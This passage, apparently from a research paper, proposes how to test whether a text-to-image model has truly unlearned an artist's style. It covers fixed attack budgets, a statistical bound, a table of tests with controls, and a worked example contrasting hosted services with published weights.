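A fixed budget makes success possible to define. Safes carry ratings for how many minutes they withstand an attack with given tools, and nobody takes this to mean that they will withstand every attack. A tester could likewise allow 20 paintings, 1,000 search steps and 500 images, and ask whether the style appears more often than in the control. If it appears in a share $p_u$ of $n$ images from the unlearned model and a share $p_c$ of $n$ control images, an approximate 95% upper limit on the true difference is

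$$p_u-p_c+1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_u(1-p_u)+p_c(1-p_c)}{n}}$$

If the rate is 5% in both groups and each has 500 images, the limit is 2.3 percentage points. The formula assumes the images are independent, so the tester should use many prompts rather than many images from a few prompts. A budget also becomes outdated as search methods improve, so a passing result should be dated.

Several scores are harder to compare than one. Authors could highlight whichever test suits their method, and two research groups with different judges might not agree on any ranking. A combined score, such as the harmonic mean that Xiao and colleagues use, makes it possible to rank methods again but harder to see which test a method did badly on. The best remedy is probably to decide before testing which results matter for the purpose, then publish all of them separately. This makes it harder to name a winner, but UA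 can no longer separate the best style methods either, so this is less of a loss than it seems.

Unlearning accuracy would still be a sensible first test, because a hosted service that fails it doesn't need the more demanding ones. Cho and colleagues suggest that passing a classifier test may be necessary but not sufficient for successful unlearning. But passing isn't necessary for equivalence to retraining, because a model trained only on the retained data may still draw the target, as CommonCanvas does with Mickey Mouse.

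### A protocol for one style

The table lists a proposed minimal set of tests. An "unfamiliar style" is one the model can't have learned, such as an invented style or a new painter's style.

| Test | What it supplies | Required control | What a pass would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with the artist's name | The name | The original model, which must produce the style | Asking by name no longer works |
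| Descriptions without the name | Words for the style's colours, shapes and brushwork | A retain-only model, or descriptions of an unfamiliar style | These descriptions produce the style no more often than in the control |
| Embedding search with 20 paintings | Much of the style | The same search on a retain-only model or for an unfamiliar style | The search finds no more than the paintings and general knowledge can explain |
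| Further training on ordinary photographs | Nothing specific to the style | A retain-only model after the same training | This training does not bring the style back |
| Further training on the 20 paintings | Much of the style | The number of steps needed by a retain-only model or for an unfamiliar style | The model has no clear head start |
| FADE | The prompts used, usually with the name | The distance between retain-only models with different seeds | On these prompts, the model behaves much like one that never learned the style |
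| Prompts for other styles and subjects | Nothing about the target | The original model | The removal did little damage elsewhere |

Inpainting and searches for starting noise are left out because they supply so much of a picture, and adding activations is left out because it brings in information from the original model.

Before testing, the tester should drop any description that doesn't produce the style in the original model, and set the budget and the largest acceptable difference from the control. People who know the artist's work should label a sample of images, including partly erased ones, to check the automatic judge. For a hosted service, it is enough to test prompts with names, descriptions, and other styles and subjects, plus uploads if the service allows them. A publisher of weights needs every test except FADE, which is most useful for erasure requests when used with the company's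 training records.

Suppose an unlearned model shows the style in none of 500 images generated from prompts that name the artist. With prompts that describe the style, it shows the style in 6% of images, against 5% for the control, and the upper limit on the difference is 3.4 percentage points. With an embedding search, it shows the style in 60%, against 15% for the control. If the tester had decided to accept a difference of up to 5 points with descriptions and the model still drew other things well, a hosted service could reasonably use it to keep a promise to the artist, but a company that published the same weights could not honestly claim that the model had lost the style.
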